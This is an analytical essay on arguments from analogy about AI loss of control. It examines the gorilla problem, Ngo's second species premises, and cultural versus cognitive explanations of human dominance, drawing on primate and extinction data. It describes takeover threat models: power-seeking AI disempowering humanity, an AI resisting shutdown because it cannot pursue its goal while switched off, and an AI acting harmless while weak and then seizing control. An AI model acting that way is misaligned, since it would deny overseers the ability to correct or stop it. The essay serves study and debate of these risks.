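# Analogies for relations between humans and a much more capable intelligence

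## What an argument from analogy has to show

An argument from analogy infers that, because two situations are alike in some respects, what holds in the first probably holds in the second. Much of the debate about whether humans could lose control to a much more capable AI relies on such arguments, because no one has observed a mind far more capable than a human one. So far, AI systems beat the best humans only at particular tasks. People therefore reason from cases that seem similar. Humans out-think gorillas, and gorillas now survive where humans let them (the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem). Modern humans replaced the Neanderthals. Small Spanish armies toppled the Aztec and Inca empires. A sceptic answers that Einstein's intelligence would not get him out of a prison cell.

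Such analogies date back at least to June 1863, when The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler argued that humans were building their own successors. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off for it, since the machines would need people to feed and repair them. Butler, who was at least half joking, then called for the destruction of every machine. He repeated the comparison with the horse and the dog in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Turing (1951) cited in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Turing thought that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

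### Source, target and disanalogy

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have living creatures too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* applies this argument to Mars to explain the parts of an argument from analogy. Earth is the source case, the known situation from which the argument starts, and Mars is the target case, the unknown one. The argument infers from the features they share that Mars might also have life. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens the inference, such as Mars having hardly any air. Some differences, such as Mars's redder color, don't weaken it.

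Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy supports its conclusion. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but this gives no reason to think that what swans of the same colour do, such as flocking together, is also true of congruent lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has formulated an acceptable general rule for inferences of this kind. Philosophers do have criteria, and the most useful one for the AI cases comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. In the source case, the shared features should be *causally* connected to the feature one wants to carry over, and the target should not lack anything essential to that causal connection. As a universal rule this is too strict, since it would rule out analogies in mathematics. Reid's list does badly by this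 standard, because our own moon also goes round the sun and turns on its axis but has no life.

The two cases also need not look alike. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The fact that software has no hands is therefore no objection to the gorilla argument. A critic has to argue either that AI will not stand in the same relation to humans as humans do to gorillas, or that something else about humans and gorillas produced the result.

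### Intelligence, loss of control, existential risk

Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situation by cognitive means, such as planning, learning, communicating and working out how things function. If it just meant getting what one wants, "the more intelligent party gets its way" would be true by definition, and comparing humans with gorillas could not add any support. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoids this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where "more intelligent" means only "better at things like planning, learning and communicating", and explicitly not "better at achieving objectives". Under that definition, a case can help to show whether the more intelligent party does get its way.

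A superintelligence is a system much better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. A capability gap is how much better one party is than another at the tasks that decide who gets their way. A pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, but that doesn't give it power over anyone.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems on matters that decide their future. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus. Some writers have superintelligence in mind, while Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some definitions include situations that humans can recover from, while others cover only those with no clear way back. According to a summary by ASIS International,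 an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 includes both cases where regaining control takes a lot of resources and cases where it is impossible. Stix and colleagues instead propose degrees of loss of control, from mishaps that people can contain fairly easily, through great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, to permanent and maximal harm such as extinction. The animal cases fit this scale awkwardly, because gorillas lost control of their future long ago but still exist. Stix and colleagues call that sort of outcome human disempowerment and exclude it from their study as too uncertain, but most of the analogies are about it.

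Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides of the debate use the phrase interchangeably with "catastrophic risk" and "extreme risk", and recommend keeping it for extinction alone. The wider sense, which philosophers such as Toby Ord use, suits the analogies better because gorillas have survived but their future depends on humans. It leaves open whether every permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, since the humans Butler imagines have no say but are well fed and content. Carlsmith therefore makes "this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" a separate premise from the claim that AI will disempower people.

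### The common skeleton

Take away the gorillas, the Neanderthals and the conquistadors, and the worried versions of the argument have nearly the same form:

1. When one party is much more capable than another, it gains power over the other.
2. From then on, the powerful party's goals decide how the weaker one fares.
3. AI will stand to humans as the more capable party stands to the less capable one.

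Therefore humans will lose control of their future, and will do well or badly according to what AI systems aim at.

The best-known instance is the second species argument, on which AI more capable than humans would stand to us as we stand to other species. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 version by the research group AI Impacts, starts from the premise that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. It concludes that the arrival of a cognitively superior "species" would take the future out of human control and make it far less valuable. The claim about value does not follow from the three steps above. They lead to human dependence on AI, but dependents can be treated well, as many pet dogs are. The claim needs a further premise, that the AI's goals will be bad for people, and the gorilla comparison provides little evidence about what an AI's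 goals will be.

The claim that capability brings power also has obvious counterexamples. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense, and Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees and mice. A defender can reply that extra intelligence gives a species little power over others until it passes a threshold, where it can plan far ahead and accumulate technology. Beyond that point, extra intelligence gives it an enormous amount of power. This is plausible, but it reduces the evidence from a general pattern with thousands of instances to a single case of one species crossing the threshold once. The argument also needs AI to gain comparable power over humans, who have already crossed it.

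To stand in the required relation to humans, AI must be more capable than they are, and it must also be a *party* to the relation, something that pursues objectives based on a picture of the world, as the calculator does not. Carlsmith makes this explicit by limiting the worry to systems that have advanced capability, make and carry out plans, and understand accurately enough what gaining power over people would achieve. Someone who expects very capable AI to remain a tool can accept everything about the gorillas and still deny that the analogy applies to AI.

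### Four questions for every case

If Hesse is right that the causes have to carry over, then the thing to examine in each case is why the stronger party came out on top and why the weaker one fared as it did. Four questions get at most of this:

1. Where did the stronger party's power come from?
2. What did the stronger party want?
3. Who held the advantages at the start?
4. Did the weaker party make or shape the stronger one?

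A conquest that succeeded through disease or numbers is weak evidence about the effects of intelligence, however clever the conquerors were. It may still bear on AI if AI systems could have numbers on their side, but that is a separate argument. The winners' motives also matter, because the weaker party's fate can result from the winners' hatred, indifference or affection, or from its usefulness to them, and a case of one kind is poor evidence about another.

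Starting advantages are easy to overlook. Humans own the computers, the power stations and the armies, and a new AI system starts out on hardware that somebody else can switch off. A source case in which the stronger party began with better weapons therefore leaves out the hard part, which is how a party with only its intelligence could gain resources or power.

Carlsmith thinks the more important weakness of the chimpanzee comparison is the difference in who made whom. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. This large difference favours the optimist, but it doesn't refute the comparison because, as Carlsmith adds, having some control over a process doesn't guarantee the result one wanted.

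### Possible, likely, vivid

How much a disanalogy matters depends on what someone is using the analogy *for*.

If an analogy is meant to show only that something is possible, one good case is enough. Zoos, for example, show that the physically stronger animal does not always end up in charge. An analogy can also show that an idea deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the drug might also kill pain, and trials on animals and then on humans confirmed this. The resemblance to morphine only had to be enough to justify the trials. That is harder to justify with superintelligence, because people are worried about the trial itself.

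Showing that an outcome is *likely* takes far more than showing that it is possible. One would have to collect all the relevant cases, including those that count against the conclusion, see how often the weaker party lost out, and then argue that AI belongs among them. Several analogies supporting the same conclusion are stronger than one, as textbooks say, but only to the extent that they don't all share a flaw. If gorillas, squirrels and Neanderthals all played no part in creating the stronger party, a fourth case like these adds very little to the argument about AI.

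Sometimes an analogy is meant only to make an idea vivid. Carlsmith's 2024 line "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans" is an example. Carlsmith offers it for when there is time for only two sentences, and says the logic is "very far from airtight". AI Impacts quotes both the line and this verdict. Using an analogy this way is fine as long as the listener doesn't take it as evidence.

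### The case against AI analogies in general

Critics of the whole practice object that an analogy can give people the impression of a specific, credible model of how AI will behave when no such model exists. The source case also seems chosen to suit the conclusion. Suppose someone compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is adorable for years and then capable of tearing off its keeper's face. They could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee shows that a friendly-looking creature can turn out dangerous, but although it is more frightening than the retriever, it is no better evidence of how AI will turn out. Comparisons to aliens and wild animals also suggest a stranger with no shared history, whereas developers train AI on human writing, test it, and select it for being useful to people. The critics recommend arguing about AI directly instead of using analogies.

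People do argue directly about the risk from AI. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes one that makes no comparison with another species. On this argument, humans will build systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to achieve them, so that AI ends up directing the future against human interests. Carlsmith's argument has more steps. It runs from the feasibility of powerful planning systems by 2070, through the incentives to build them and the difficulty of getting their objectives right, to systems that seek power, disempower humanity and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. Such numbers can be disputed, but it is clear which premise a critic is disputing. The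 objection is correct that this is an advantage over the gorilla analogy.

Carlsmith's argument still relies partly on analogy. Its premises rest on the idea that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, and the evidence for that idea is what humans have done to the planet. The human case is used here to support one premise rather than the entire conclusion, which makes the analogy easier to check.

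Those who worry about AI also reply that sceptics rely on analogies just as heavily. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect examples in *AI Risk Skepticism*. One is that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another is that nobody rushed to write rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly. The survey also reproduces a rejoinder to the Mars analogy: humanity is already putting substantial resources into building ever more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the aeroplane analogy by saying that AI is already in the air. In both rejoinders, the critic identifies a difference, explains why it matters and offers a closer analogy.

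Both sides argue from analogy, which doesn't make either side's analogies good but does suggest that analogies are harder to avoid than they seem. Even the sober forecast that AI will keep developing gradually, under growing oversight, is an analogy from the last few years to the next few. Replying that "AI is different" isn't enough to reject an analogy, because the same reply could be made to any precedent. Someone who cites the gorillas when they help, but calls superintelligence beyond comparison when a precedent is reassuring, holds a view that no case could count against. A disanalogy has to identify a particular difference and give a reason to think it would change the outcome.

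## Gorillas and chimpanzees under human power

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on human decisions about forests, farmland and hunting. Russell's gorilla problem is the worry that very capable AI could put humans in the gorillas' position. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI Impacts quotes, he defines it as the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article from the same year, Russell writes that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it".

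The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the comparison with chimpanzees to argue against people who expect to be able to switch off a dangerous AI. In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, but that the fate of chimpanzees now depends much more on humans than on chimpanzees. He asked why chimpanzees hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they had reasons to and humans do have an off switch of sorts, which he illustrated by miming choking. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this than we are.

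Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees is a bit unfair to people who would rely on an off switch. Chimpanzees never had a switch that would stop all humans at once, and never knew they might need one. People own the power supply, and some have worried about thinking machines since Butler's letter of 1863. Bostrom also doubts the off switch because people may depend on a system too heavily to turn it off, and he gives the internet as an example. He may well be right, but this reason has nothing to do with chimpanzees and would apply even to a system with no intelligence.

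*Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the shortest version of the argument. Its only premise is that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, meaning AIs with the broad abilities of a human mind) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith admits that the logic has holes. One is that the premise already describes AI as more powerful than humans, whereas Russell and Bostrom start from AI that is more intelligent and have to show that this would make it more powerful. Anyone who doubts that step will doubt Carlsmith's premise too.

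### Ngo's four premises

The AI researcher Richard Ngo did the most to turn the comparison into an argument that people can check. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, rests the second species argument on four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and because some of the resulting goals will grow in scope.
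3. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Autonomous AIs with such goals would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Therefore, unless people prevent it, humans will probably lose control of their future.

The ape analogy supports only the premise about gaining control. Even there, Ngo says the outcome depends on conditions that have no counterpart in the history of gorillas: how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict them, and how well people cooperate with each other.

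The ape case doesn't show that the other premises are true: that someone will build superhuman AI, that such an AI would be an agent, and that its goals would conflict with ours. It can't show the last two because it starts with both in place. Humans are agents, and they want the land that gorillas live on. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman of OpenAI says that two species will come into conflict *if* both want the same thing and only one can have it. When that condition isn't met, a gap in power can be harmless. Carlsmith's essay discusses the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which a filmmaker dives every day to visit an octopus until she rides on his hand. He had little to fear from her and wanted her company.

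Ngo also ranks the premises by confidence, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold. Ngo is most confident that people will build much more intelligent AI, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that AI and human goals will conflict, and least confident that AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. The comparison with apes therefore supports the premise about control, which Ngo already finds fairly easy to accept, but not the two premises Ngo doubts most. Ngo worries that the reasoning about AI goals may rely too heavily on treating AIs like people, but finds it unclear how else to reason about them. Ngo also points out that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence, and would have got nowhere without that drive.

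Defenders get the missing premise from a different argument. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that a machine will try to stay switched on whatever its objective is, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Bostrom gives the cartoonish example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, which does amusing things while it is weak but takes over the world and sticks electrodes into people's faces once it is superintelligent. Both replies depend on the system pursuing its objective single-mindedly, and a sceptic would dispute much of the argument on that point. Facts about gorillas can't settle that dispute, because it is about how AI systems work.

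Someone can have doubts about the argument and still take it seriously. Ngo borrows an illustration from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth within the next century. Even if people doubted that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, it would make sense to put a lot of effort into preparing. Ngo warns against taking this reasoning too far, for instance by insisting that AI safety should be a top priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1 per cent. Ngo thinks that if the chance were that low, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion that needed clearing up first.

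### How persuasive people find it

There is little evidence on how well the species comparison, which Carlsmith uses as a quick introduction to AI risk, works on people who have never thought about the subject. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports a survey of about 570 Americans over four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

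In the main round, 65 per cent of participants kept the same estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The second species argument was in the middle group for raising estimates. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as events moving too fast for people to keep up, did better. Every argument had an average rating between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was. The control text, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, was also in that range and ranked third. If people find that about as compelling a reason to fear AI as the second species argument, the ratings don't measure much. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", which seems fair. In the first round, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

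### Elephants, moths and calculators

Humans are cleverer than other apes and are in charge, but even the premise that the apes do support also requires that humans are in charge because they are cleverer.

AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. This is a weak counterexample on its own, because elephants and moths want hardly any of the same things. A better test would be two species that compete for the same food or territory. AI Impacts' later list of arguments replaces the moths with beetles, which has the same problem. But the objection succeeds against the claim that intelligence brings dominance *in general*, because it is hard to think of any species besides our own that has used its intelligence to decide the fate of many others.

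The defender then has to argue that intelligence suddenly starts to matter a great deal above some threshold. This idea has some independent support. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) cites earlier observations that cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what the last one knew, emerges only once individuals are good enough at solving problems. Below a certain level, animals don't produce information reliable enough to be worth copying. This would explain why elephants get so little power from being cleverer than moths. It also makes the threshold one for culture, which is important to the argument below.

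Calculators are a different sort of counterexample, since they beat everyone at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Russell lists this among arguments that "hardly merit refutation", and it is a poor reason not to worry about superintelligence, which would be better than humans at nearly everything. Russell also points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, yet this hasn't given them power. Being better at a single mental task is therefore neither enough for power nor necessary for it.

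However, AI Impacts uses the calculator to make the better point that "cognitive abilities" covers many things, and nobody has shown which of them gave humans power over other animals. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether a particular AI has the relevant abilities. An AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still lack the abilities that gave humans this power.

AI Impacts draws a third objection from human history. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is evidence against inferring extinction from a gap in power. It is weaker evidence against the gorilla argument, which concerns control. The independence of former colonies also offers little reassurance, because colonised people were the same species as their rulers and could learn to use everything their rulers had,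 which gorillas can't do.

### Brains or culture?

The most serious objection is that humans owe their power to knowledge they share and accumulate over generations, rather than to individual intelligence. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly from that of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also has banks and the internet to help him cooperate with millions of strangers, while Alice can hope at best for an occasional large meeting of tribes. Geniuses in Bob's society don't live very differently from him.

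Clever people can do very badly without the right culture. Carlsmith suspects that in many places a person without education or help would do worse than a chimpanzee. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* gives the example of Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. Burke's party had advanced technology and spent a long time in the desert, but the expedition ended in disaster in a land where Aboriginal people had lived for many thousands of years.

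A culture can contain knowledge that no single member could work out. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious damage over the years, so even a bright person who tried a shorter recipe would notice nothing wrong. The same paper argues that fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce things that no single genius could invent. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork developed through a series of worse versions.

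Bostrom's own talk provides some evidence for this view. He said that if the Earth were a year old, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. By those figures, humans have existed for 300 times as long as they have had industry. For much of that time their brains were about as good as ours, so something other than better brains must have brought about the industrial era.

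Bostrom answers that technology is the immediate cause of human power, but brains are the ultimate cause because they produced the technology. To show how small the difference in brains may be, Bostrom compares the physicist Ed Witten with Kanzi, an ape who learned to use 200 symbols. About 250,000 generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with Kanzi. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom infers that fairly minor changes to the brain took us "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) had already credited the brain with complex social organisation and accumulated knowledge, which the cultural explanation relies on.

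Both explanations can be true. Brains explain why humans and not chimpanzees accumulated a culture, and that culture explains why Bob has so much more power than Alice. But the AI argument depends on what happens when a better mind enters a world where modern humans already have that culture, and the history of apes and humans contains no such event.

### Toddlers against apes

If humans simply had more brainpower than other apes, they should do better at every kind of task. If their main advantage is a talent for learning from each other, small children should beat apes at social tasks and do about equally well at the rest. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The children were two and a half years old, had been talking for about a year and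 were several years away from school. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, where they had grown up in close contact with people.

Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach food. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution someone had shown them, follow a gaze or a pointing finger, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

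| Percentage of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Reaching food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |

The absolute scores mean little because participants could get some tasks right by guessing, but not others. The pattern across species matters more, and it fits the cultural prediction well. The children did no better overall than the chimpanzees in dealing with objects, and were much worse with the stick. Their biggest lead was in learning from a demonstration.

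The children did do better at judging causes before touching anything, such as using the rattle to tell which of two shaken cups held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be a broader one, the ability to understand causes that can't be seen, such as other people's thoughts.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object that experimenters making such comparisons test apes in cages and children outside them, recruit the two groups differently, and compare toddlers with apes who are mostly much older. Most seriously, the children have spent their whole lives among people who point at things, and most of the apes haven't. In an earlier study of pointing by another research group, the two apes who had grown up in human cultural surroundings did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated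 part of the criticism. Their apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain the apes' low social scores, but that doesn't address the difference in upbringing.

The criticism casts doubt on the claim that evolution gave children their social skills, but not on the importance of culture. If apes raised among humans do better on human tests, then what an animal can do depends even more on the society it grows up in.

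A follow-up study gives another reason to doubt the tests. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes. The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use, and at none of the social tasks. Perhaps social intelligence barely changed between monkeys and apes and then rose sharply in the human line, which would fit the threshold idea. Or perhaps tests aimed at human skills are too crude to detect differences among other primates, as Schmitt and colleagues suggest.

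The comparison with toddlers makes "humans are more intelligent than apes" look too vague to support the gorilla argument, because the relevant advantage may be quite specific. It is still a mental advantage, though. Learning from others and communicating are part of intelligence as Carlsmith defines it, so a critic who says "culture, not intelligence" separates the two too sharply. AI Impacts seems to have accepted this point, since the later version of its second species argument attributes human dominance to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities".

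### What the cultural explanation means for AI

If culture is the main source of human power, being somewhat cleverer than a person doesn't by itself enable an AI to dominate anybody. On its own, such an AI is like Alice. AI Impacts points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary intelligence. People who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent superweapons on its own are comparing it with one human instead of a society.

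But unlike Alice, AI systems can start from much of what humanity has written down, and the best guess in the same AI Impacts essay is that they will easily outdo humans at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating with each other. In that case the cultural explanation strengthens the analogy, because chimpanzees fell behind when they couldn't build up knowledge the way humans do, and humans might fall behind systems that do it faster. Ngo makes a similar point in an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo thinks people underrate cultural evolution, and expects the interactions among many AIs to matter because developers can copy a trained model cheaply. Carlsmith adds that companies and countries, though powerful, still rely on human abilities and respond to human values in important ways, while a group made up entirely of AIs would not.

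An experiment with people gives some idea of what such a group would need. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had human participants and learning bots invent virtual artefacts. Individual reasoning mattered a good deal, but groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Groups did best when it was easy to learn from others and when the population was large and only *partially* connected. The first condition favours AI systems that can pass on everything they know, but a crowd of identical systems in constant contact might all settle on the same idea.

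Inheriting human culture might not give AI all the power that people get from their society, because much of that power depends on a person's place in it. AI Impacts stresses that this power varies enormously with whether someone has a job, has legal rights, gets paid, or is the president. People may choose not to give AI systems such positions. If an AI's earnings go to its owner, its work adds to the owner's power. Some knowledge also isn't on the internet, because it exists in habits or in the layout of a factory. And an AI that is twice as clever as anyone else gets a bigger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good.

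Humans can also use what AI produces, whereas gorillas could never use human inventions. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI agent that makes art, which would be much faster than an artist of 2015 but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people keep getting tools as good as the agents, the gap between humans and AI agents may stay much smaller than the gap between gorillas and humans. This is far from certain, because the tools might be worse at long tasks in which each step has to serve the final goal, and it may be impossible to train such capable tools without also producing agents.

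On balance, the cultural explanation seems right about humans, and it changes which AI systems the gorilla comparison fits. The comparison is a poor fit for a single system that is a bit more capable than a person and does work that people check and own. It fits much better when large numbers of systems share what they learn, coordinate more closely than people can, and hold positions that let them act on what they learn. Even then, AI systems differ from early humans, who needed nothing from gorillas to build up their knowledge. AI systems start with human knowledge, run on human hardware, and get only the access that people give them. People could withhold that access, but they have strong commercial reasons not to, because a system is more useful if it can read files, send messages and spend money.

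## Squirrels, ants and emus: what people do to animals they do not hate

When builders clear a wood to put up houses, the squirrels living there lose their nests and food, although the builders have nothing against squirrels. People who worry about AI use cases like this to argue that a superintelligence could do humans enormous harm without being hostile to them. They also use squirrels and ants to argue separately that humans would be unable to foresee or understand what a superintelligence could do. The two claims often appear together, but either could be true without the other. For example, a tenant can understand an eviction and still have to leave, and a baby can benefit from its parents' care while understanding almost none of it.

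On the podcast Triggernometry (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that squirrels have no concept of how people could kill them all, because they don't know about guns or traps. When a host asked why an AI would hurt people, he answered that it wouldn't hate them but would want something else. For instance, it might cool the whole planet to make computers run more efficiently, and everyone would freeze. Yampolskiy admitted that such examples are "not grounded in anything". The examples are meant only to show that a lack of concern would be enough to kill people.

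Yampolskiy also used ants in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, written with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt. They write that an ant has no idea what it is like to have a mind like Einstein's, and that people who expect to control a superintelligence are like an ant hoping to control the football game going on around it. Hunt and Yampolskiy think the best humans could hope for is "benign neglect". In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes a version from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that doesn't depend on what ants understand. Yudkowsky says that people who put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap are trying to build a skyscraper, not to kill the ants.

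### Nobody has tried to exterminate the ants

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer points out that humans are vastly smarter than ants and have not tried to exterminate them. He says that highly intelligent people don't generally try to kill off less intelligent people, and that they are less likely than others to want to harm anyone. He grants that a single intelligent species is not much evidence, but thinks the evidence we have doesn't suggest that intelligence inevitably brings a wish to destroy lesser minds.

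This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an AI would want to kill people just because it was intelligent. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because the builders in his analogy have no wish to destroy ants. The comparison between cleverer and less clever people doesn't help much either, because both groups have human emotions and live under the same laws, and an AI might share neither with us.

Ants are also a convenient choice of animal because they are tiny, numerous and live almost everywhere, so people can destroy many nests without endangering ants in general. A fairer test would look at what has happened to wild animals as a whole.

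Fewer species have died out than many people think. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) describes a study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 documented plant and animal extinctions over the past 500 years, about one in 2,000 of the nearly two million species they covered. Losses rose steeply through the 1800s and early 1900s and then slowed. Mammals did worse than most. According to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Wiens's team found that just under 2 per cent of mammal genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared in those 500 years, compared with under 0.5 per cent of genera overall. These counts leave out species that vanished before anyone recorded them, and by some estimates species are now dying out at up to a thousand times the natural rate.

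The causes of these extinctions support Yudkowsky, though. The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* attributes most of the past extinctions to invasive species on islands. According to the Spanish research centre CREAF (2026), Hawaii has lost 70 per cent of its land birds and the island of Rodrigues all of its native reptiles. CREAF lists rats, cats, goats, pigs and forest clearing among the causes of island extinctions. Many island animals had evolved without large predators and were very trusting. Few of the people who brought the cats and pigs can have wanted to wipe out the local birds, and most of those who brought rats did so by accident. Today the main threat is habitat destruction, as in the example of the squirrels and the houses.

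Extinction counts also leave out declines in the surviving species. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes and wild mammals 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works. The total weight of whales, seals and other marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, although only about 2 per cent of their species are recorded as extinct. A 70 per cent fall in the human population would not be benign neglect, even though about two and a half billion people would remain.

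The decline started long before 1850. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85 per cent over the last 100,000 years, though the early figures are uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises the media and campaigners for largely ignoring this uncertainty, even though Bar-On and colleagues, whose 2018 estimates they rely on, warned that the values from before humans were very hard to estimate.

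Over the same period the total weight of mammals on Earth rose enormously, because farming lets the land support far more people and livestock. Humans could spare more of the wealth they have created for wild animals, but the animals have no claim on it and get only what people choose to leave them. So even if a superintelligence created so much wealth that it could easily spare enough for humans, as one hopeful argument about AI holds, it might not do so.

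### Why rats do better than wolves

Squirrels are an odd example of harm from humans, because some of them do very well near people. In the nineteenth century, British landowners, who presumably liked squirrels, released North American grey squirrels on their estates as ornaments. The greys spread through woods, parks and gardens, and the native red squirrel disappeared from most of England and Wales, largely because the greys compete with it for food and carry a virus that kills it.

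Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) gives other examples of animals that have gained or lost because of people. Foxes, rabbits and rats can live alongside people on farms and in cities in a way that wolves and lions cannot. People have also hunted many of the largest mammals, some to extinction. Deer have multiplied in Europe and North America, largely because people got rid of so many wolves and lynxes. The white-tailed deer alone now makes up about 12 per cent of the weight of all wild land mammals, and ten species together make up around 40 per cent.

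The animals that do well near people tend to breed fast, need little space and eat whatever is available, including what people throw away. Those that do badly tend to need a lot of land that people also want, be worth hunting, or be dangerous to people and their livestock. Intelligence doesn't explain the difference, since rats are thriving and gorillas are not. Human affection doesn't explain it either, since people put a lot of effort into killing rats and many people love whales.

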